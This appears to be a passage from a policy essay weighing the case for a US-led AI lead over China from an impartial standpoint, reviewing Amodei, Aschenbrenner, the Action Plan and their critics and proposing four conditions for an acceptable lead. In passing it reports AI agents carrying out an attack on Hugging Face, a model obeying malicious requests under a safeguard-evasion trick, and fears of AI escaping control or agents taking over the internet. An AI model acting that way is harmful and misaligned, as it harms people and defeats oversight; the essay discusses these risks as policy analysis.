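Most of these writers had something to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Aschenbrenner now invests in AI. The Action Plan came from officials who answer to American voters. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything Amodei asks for. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's, and has promised outside evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices.

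### Whose interests the arguments appeal to

Each text mixes reasons that matter only to one country or coalition with reasons that matter to everyone.

| Text | Reasons for the country or coalition | Reasons for everyone | Offer to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | The free world's survival is at stake | Dictators with superintelligence might rule forever; a close race leaves no time for safety | Peaceful uses of AI and non-interference, if they give up rival projects |
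| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Democracies need military superiority | AI could cure most diseases and make poor countries much richer | Benefits, if they support the coalition |
| Action Plan (2025) | Dominance brings wealth and security | Almost none | American AI to buy |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Democracies must outpace autocracies | Humans could lose control of AI; Chinese citizens would suffer most from AI repression | A worldwide taboo on the worst uses |
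| Anthropic (2026) | American networks and armed forces need protection | Repression could become automatic; a close race discourages safety work | American AI to buy, and safety talks |
| Amodei on the coalition (2026) | AI will be the main source of military power | Autocracies might become permanent | Membership, if they meet its standards |
| Amodei on pacing (2026) | Slowing must not cost the United States its lead | More time makes AI safer | A possible agreement with China later |

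Of the strategy documents, the Action Plan comes closest to plain national priority. It promises a golden age of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". Foreigners appear mainly as customers who might turn to rivals if American companies didn't supply them.

An impartialist can set aside the reasons in the second column and see how much of the policy the remaining reasons support. They still support keeping the most powerful AI away from China's security services, which could use it to replace the people who now carry out surveillance and arrests. They also support concern about Chinese safety standards. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common trick for evading safeguards was used, compared with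 8% for American models. But American companies are not safe by any absolute standard. American AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Equal concern for everyone's welfare doesn't support other parts of the policy. In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese AI companies don't compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. A clinic in Nairobi that runs a cheap Chinese model would gain nothing from that.

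Amodei's rule on weapons also gives extra protection to compatriots. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, because he thinks nothing justifies using them against Americans, but allow them against foreign adversaries such as an invading army. He supports the ban partly because machines might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. That concern applies equally to civilians in a foreign city that American forces occupy. A rule against using such weapons on civilians anywhere would still let Ukraine defend itself.

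### Critics who argue from the racer's own interest

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads an institute that campaigns for limits on AI, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the coalition that built it first would probably lose control of it, and winning would be national suicide. Tegmark proposed that the United States and China instead each hold their own AI companies to safety standards, as they do drug and aircraft makers. No company could yet show that superhuman AI was safe, so the standards would stop its development in both countries. Companies could still build AI tools for specific purposes such as medicine.

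In his view, neither government would need to trust the other much, because neither wants to be overthrown by a machine. But this works only if both believe the danger is serious. A government that thought AI was easy to control would see its rival's restraint as an opportunity.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also address those who favor racing. They argue that racing would make nuclear conflict more likely and leave safety researchers too little time, and that winning might not bring complete domination. They add that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

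In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the racers' own assumptions. They argue that if every great power knows superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a race risks a pre-emptive attack, rushed safety work and power that no parliament or court could check. They add that all three dangers grow with the size of the advantage.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that each state gets 4 from joint restraint, 3 from winning alone while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 from holding back while its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of racing is 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above a half, and inspections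 can raise *p*. But if winning alone is worth 5, racing is better however trustworthy the rival is. Much of the argument between Amodei and his critics is about whether winning alone is better or worse than joint restraint.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts more of Amodei's position than the others do. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough military and economic strength to defend themselves. But he objects that the argument doesn't show how China leading in AI would result in China dominating democracies. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. A country with a better model also still needs minerals, factories and trained crews before it can use drones. He asks which capability would give China its advantage, whether American defences could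 counter it, and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release.

Bauschard also finds an inconsistency in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape its makers' control but assumes that Chinese AI will obey the state that owns it. The inconsistency is smaller than Bauschard suggests, because Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese domination as separate dangers. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks.

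### What equal concern adds

These critics mostly argue that racing is bad for the United States. That argument is the most likely to persuade an American official, but its strength depends on the facts. If researchers solved the control problem and China had no way to retaliate, the United States would have little self-interested reason not to seek dominance, but the impartialist's objections would remain.

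*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, comes closer to this view. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated these threats as dangers to the nation, to be met with armies and deterrence, rather than as dangers to humanity. Treating AI as a danger to humanity takes into account everyone it could harm.

Most of those people would have no say in the plan. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, some 13% of humanity. If these countries gambled with superintelligence, the other 87% would face the same danger without having voted for anyone who made the decision. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, but voters in Nigeria or Indonesia could influence his coalition only if their governments joined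 it.

The offers in the table are also unenforceable. Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China once it was clear that the United States would win. By then China would have every reason to accept but no way to hold the United States to its word. Amodei's coalition would rest on agreements among sovereign states, which give some protection to members but none to non-members.

Amodei also wants the coalition to work partly by making it "less and less attractive" for countries to stay outside. A dictator can bear exclusion more easily than his subjects, who can't vote to join. This is in tension with one of the best impartial reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the Chinese people have the most to fear from the party's use of AI and no voice in what it does. An impartialist could support denying the Chinese army advanced chips, but would need a very strong reason to use a cancer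 drug as leverage against a patient's government.

### What a lead could buy

Defenders of the strategy reply that a lead benefits everyone because it gives the leader time to make AI safe. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress want to extend the American lead to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also recommend developing verification technology so that states that distrust each other can make agreements.

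A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to make its systems safer. With a seven-month lead, American companies could test a dangerous system for up to seven extra months before Chinese companies caught up. If they used that time to build the next system instead, nobody would be any safer. Amodei wants to slow down and use some of the lead for safety, but also to keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian). President Trump rejected slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

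Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than either man assumes. Chinese companies stay close partly by copying, so ChinaTalk expects that if American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing, their rivals would have less to copy and the gap might hardly change. Restricting American computing power would shrink the lead more, by roughly three months for each halving. These rough calculations suggest that the United States could begin to slow down before it has widened its lead.

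Deterrence is the argument an impartialist can accept most easily. If democracies can block an AI-assisted attack or respond to it, everyone who would have suffered in the war benefits. Bauschard agrees. But deterrence requires only enough strength to make an attack fail, and an overwhelming lead could provoke one. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan before an American advantage became permanent.

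Amodei also argues that a strong position produces better agreements. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. They could start by banning AI help with biological weapons and testing powerful models before release, and might later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself.

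Amodei's dates make the bargaining position hard to rely on. It would arrive three to five years from September 2026, between autumn 2029 and autumn 2031, but Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, the bargaining position would come after the time when the world most needed an agreement. Domestic rules could cover part of this gap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes American legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

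The nuclear record only partly supports the argument from strength. The United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more land-based ones. A country with a strong lead can therefore get a narrow agreement, but its rival may refuse to limit the weapons themselves until it has nearly caught up.

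How the leader describes its rival may matter too. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and that talks would go better if they began with what both sides stand to lose. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Chinese officials have their own reasons to say this, but Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead makes the charge easier to believe.

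### A lead that an impartialist could accept

An impartialist could support a democratic lead, but only if it were limited, temporary and open to others, and people outside the leading democracies could check that it stayed that way.

1. **Limits on use.** The coalition would renounce attacks on other states' nuclear forces and power grids, except in reply to an attack, and would give foreign civilians the protections it gives its own. Amodei already wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors sit inside banks. Some of them could come from countries outside the coalition, such as India or Brazil. They could see how a company trained a model and what rules it built in. They probably couldn't see secret military uses, so this condition would be the hardest to verify, and the coalition would have to accept shared control over some of its computers to make its promise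 credible.

2. **Shared benefits.** The coalition would start paying before it had won. The seven members listed above produce about $65 trillion a year between them. A levy of half a per cent would raise about $325 billion, or roughly $400 for each of the world's 800 million poorest people, and anyone could check whether the money had arrived. Money, medicines and crop advice carry little military risk. Where publishing a model would be too dangerous, the coalition could share what it produces.

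3. **A route to join.** Amodei comes closest to meeting this one. He would admit countries that are not natural allies once they meet the coalition's standards, and would ideally like the whole world to join. But somebody has to judge whether a country qualifies, and the leading state has an interest in the answer. It may not qualify itself. Members would need safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, which include closing the legal loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk. By his own account that loophole is still open. The coalition could begin by passing its own test, then let a panel including non-members assess the applicants, China among them.

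4. **An end point.** Anthropic writes that the competition has no finish line, which means that its policy has none either. The coalition could set one by promising to slow down whenever its lead passed 12 months. Embedded evaluators would know about the models that companies keep private, so they could measure the gap more accurately than outsiders who see only public releases. Chip controls could also expire on a fixed date unless the coalition published a reason to renew them. Such a cap would not make China feel safe, but it would tell Beijing that the window was not about to close for good.

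None of the seven texts meets all four conditions, and the Action Plan meets none. An impartialist still need not want China to lead, since Beijing's cooperation organisation meets only the third condition, a route for others to join. An impartialist who judges American leadership less dangerous than Chinese leadership can still support defences, safety testing and a modest lead, while opposing any attempt to turn that lead into a decisive advantage.

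The coalition could meet some of the conditions on its own, before China decides how to respond. It could put an expiry date on its chip controls, start the levy and invite foreign evaluators. These steps cost much less than the race, so an advocate who says the lead is for everyone's benefit has little reason to refuse them. If officials reject even these steps, foreigners can reasonably conclude that the lead is mainly for the benefit of the people who hold it.
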